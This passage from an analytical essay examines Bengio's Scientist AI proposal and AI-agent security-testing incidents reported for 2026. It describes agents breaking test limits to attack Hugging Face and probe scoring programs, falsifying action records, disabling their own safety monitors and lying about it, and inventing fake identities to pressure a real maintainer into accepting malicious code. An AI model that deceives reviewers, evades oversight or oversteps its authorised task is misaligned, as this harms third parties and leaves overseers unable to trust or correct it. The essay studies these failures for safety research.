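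This protection fails if someone can corrupt the labels. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, suggested that language models could label the sources and help compile the verified facts for an early version. Bengio said that was exactly the plan. He also expected a small percentage of errors to make little difference, which seems reasonable if the errors are scattered. But an error rate of 0.1% in a billion records would mean a million wrong labels, and a scheming language model could choose which records to mislabel. It might need only a few hundred to mark a dangerous chemical as safe.

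Mislabelling can also cause training to select for errors, without any scheming. If the labelling program labels drug makers' announcements as measurements, training will favour a Predictor whose predictions take them as fact.

### Turning a predictor back into an agent

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that someone could ask the system how to cure cancer and receive steps that include building an AI agent to do it. The Predictor returns only probabilities, so a person or program would have to suggest the steps. But a program could suggest millions of plans and keep whichever the Predictor rates most likely to work, which brings back the problem of searches that favour harmful plans.

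Such a search can make the Predictor's scattered mistakes dangerous by collecting them, even if the Predictor isn't scheming. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves only one harmful plan in 10,000. If a program tries a million harmful plans, about 100 will get through.

Bengio recognizes this danger. He told 80,000 Hours that the situation is "hopeless" against a fully adversarial agent, because no guardrail is perfect. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together as one network, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit the guardrail's weak points. The guardrail would also estimate its uncertainty and reject cases it can't judge well. The 2026 paper doesn't prove that such an agent would be safe, and explicitly excludes agents built on top of the Predictor.

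The same essay argues that the best way to do science is to actively seek out information, which a pure predictor can't do. Bengio answers that the Predictor can estimate how much information each possible experiment would provide, and that scaffold code or people can then choose one. For example, an experiment that will settle which of two equally likely theories is true provides one bit of information, while one that would give the same result under either theory provides none. Whatever chooses and runs the experiments acts in the world, so it needs its own safeguards.

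### What exists so far

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It specifies what a data-labeling program must do but doesn't provide one, and it leaves open exactly how developers would satisfy the formal version of consequence-invariant training. The theorem has a complete proof, but the reasons for expecting its two numbers to be small are informal. LawZero announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

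An earlier proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), argued that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI was meant to lack goals and have few ways to act. The paper acknowledged that agency might still arise unexpectedly, and the later theorem is intended to bound that chance.

In the interview Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio described two kinds of planned experiments. LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also continue training a larger existing model with the new method and measure whether the model became less deceptive and kept its abilities. His team had already had trouble measuring ability, because most of the openly available models they tried scored worse on standard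 tests after even a little extra training of any kind. This was probably because the models' developers had fitted them too closely to those tests.

Starting from an existing model is much cheaper, but Bengio said it loses the mathematical guarantee. The bound depends on R_shell, which measures how rare dangerous networks are at the start of training, when the weights are random. A language model that has already learned to imitate people may start out with the hidden goals that the method is supposed to prevent, and further training might teach it to hide them.

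LawZero's first product may well lack the guarantee for this reason. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models. Bengio thinks even a version that doesn't meet all the theorem's conditions would probably be safer than current monitors, and would give researchers more time.

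He estimated that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for more. He acknowledged that the work might not come fast enough, but thought the stakes were too high not to try.

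## How AI systems behaved at their limits in 2026

LawZero wants to keep hostile systems from forming, which is more urgent if current training already produces them. Several incidents in 2026 bear on whether it does. In the two largest, both in July, AI agents taking security tests attacked organisations and people outside the tests.

These agents could run commands, so we can't learn much from them about an oracle limited to a short list of answers. In one incident, though, the agent needed a person's approval for its harmful output and tried to get that approval by deception.

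An incident like this can come from a mistake in the setup, a system pursuing its assigned task beyond the limits people set, or a hidden goal. These causes can combine, but only a hidden goal would make the system a schemer.

### A simulation with a real internet connection

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the setup was plainly at fault. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the real internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A human tester told the same thing might have attacked the same systems, at least until something suggested that they were real.

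The misconfiguration was not the whole cause. Anthropic also found two recurring problems in the models' own behaviour, one of which was biased reasoning.

A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Only 9.2 million of them showed enough sign of internet access to get a closer look, so the result shouldn't be read as a rate of four in 481 million. Claude did the closer look, so the search depended on the judgement of the kind of system under investigation.

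### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data by exploiting one specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with fewer safeguards than the released versions and without the programs that monitor models' reasoning. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access or a way to communicate with each other, but they obtained both.

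The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave METR, which evaluates AI systems, about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

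The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. METR had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts classified 97 as seeking access to the scoring program or information about it, and 89 as looking for solutions to their tasks. An agent could be counted under more than one motive, and METR had no time to check the classifications carefully.

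Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. If every task had been equally likely to come up, the figure would have been about 22%. Most agents already had the correct flag, but they had obtained it in a forbidden way and expected the scoring program to detect this. OpenAI's version didn't check for it, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

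Impossible tasks and missing monitors in the setup contributed to the incident. But the instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw, and agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They mostly seem to have been pursuing an assigned task beyond its limits.

Training probably strengthened this tendency. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced it. In this respect, the behaviour resembles a selected error, like the unsupported citations that pharmacists rewarded.

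Some agents also risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could help only other agents. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this, so the behavior is some evidence against relying on episodic reward to stop oracles from cooperating. The evidence is ambiguous because some of these agents thought they had already lost their own chance of success, and OpenAI had trained its models to work together on certain tasks.

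The agents were poor checks on one another. One recognised that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, over 90% joined. A few refused on ethical grounds, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. Anyone who places a second AI system between an oracle and the world would need to know whether that system would join an attack or refuse.

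At least a fifth of the agents in METR's transcripts showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent successfully tested this on a small scale. Whenever METR saw an agent explain why, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people, but a false record could also mislead a human investigator.

Like other human reviewers, METR's investigators couldn't read all the transcripts, so they relied on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It wrote well over 1,000 pages. In one case it described a deceptive code submission without making the deception clear. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

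Ordinary safeguards might have prevented much of this. In later tests, OpenAI found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut its tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved those monitors after studying this incident, so they may do less well against an unfamiliar one.

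### False identities and a real maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran the other test, described in its *Incident Report*. AISI asked seven models to find protected data in simulated computer networks. It allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. It did not tell the models to avoid deceiving people.

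Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to its model Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

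The 19 actions were not independent, since most belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer must approve it. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer for approval. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

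Mistakes in the setup were partly responsible here too. In some runs, an error in AISI's instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its assigned task.

This case doesn't fit neatly into accidental error, selected error or scheming. The agent deceived people on purpose, which a selected error does not involve, but it did so for a goal AISI had given it. Where the goal came from makes little difference to the maintainer, because either way the agent was choosing its words to get past them.

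### What one refusal can establish

The maintainer's refusal is evidence that human review can stop a strategic output. The agent had studied the people it needed to persuade and adapted its approach to them, but it still failed, evidently because it could not predict this reviewer well enough.

The maintainer also had an easier job than many reviewers, because a software project usually loses little by turning down code from a stranger.

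One refusal isn't enough to establish how often review works. Maintainers who catch only half of such attempts would still catch a single attempt half the time. Suppose someone began by treating every catch rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After one refusal, they should still see a 25% chance that the rate is below half. To be 95% confident that the rate is at least 95%, they would need to see 58 independent attempts, all refused.

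Even a high q might not be enough against an agent that keeps trying, and this agent considered continuing under a new identity. AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people's vigilance.

An AI agent may try to pressure a person who refuses its work. Anthropic cites an incident in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. A reviewer who expects such retaliation may find it harder to refuse.

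### Did Mythos 5 think its targets were real?

An agent that believes it is deceiving simulated people is mistaken about its situation. AISI's first report gave mixed evidence about what Mythos 5 believed, so AISI investigated further.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

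The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes one experiment in which researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often.

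Mythos 5's faulty arguments also all concluded that targets were simulated. Ordinary confusion would probably have produced some faulty arguments that targets were real. AISI calls this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's reasoning favoured conclusions that let it carry on with the task.

The recreated targets were simulated, so a model that suspected this was right, even if its stated reasons were bad. But Mythos 5 had reasoned the same way in July, when the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it believes it is in a simulation.

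Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The replays started partway through a run that had led to an attack, so the 83% does not measure how likely Mythos 5 is to attack when given such a task from the start. But the comparison suggests that the model mattered as well as the setup.

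### Looking for hidden goals

None of these incidents establishes that a current system has a hidden goal. In the closest cases, which OpenAI disclosed in October, two of its agents weakened their own monitoring during coding tasks. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that one of them then wrongly told a programmer that it had not.

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors*, in The Indian Express, reports that two OpenAI agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. This could be overzealous obedience, or a tendency to avoid monitoring and find excuses for doing so. OpenAI is testing for that tendency, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

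Good behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training might explain the improvement, or the newer models might have recognised the test. A scheming system would behave well in any test it recognised, and so might a system with no hidden goal that had learned what testers reward.

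I think the incidents still give developers good reason to plan for hostile outputs. Mythos 5 invented people and pressured a real reviewer while working on an ordinary assignment, so a reviewer can face deliberate deception even from a system with no hidden goal. AISI (2026) also says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

These causes may become harder to tell apart. Investigators inferred the agents' motives largely from the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening in the models AISI tests before release.
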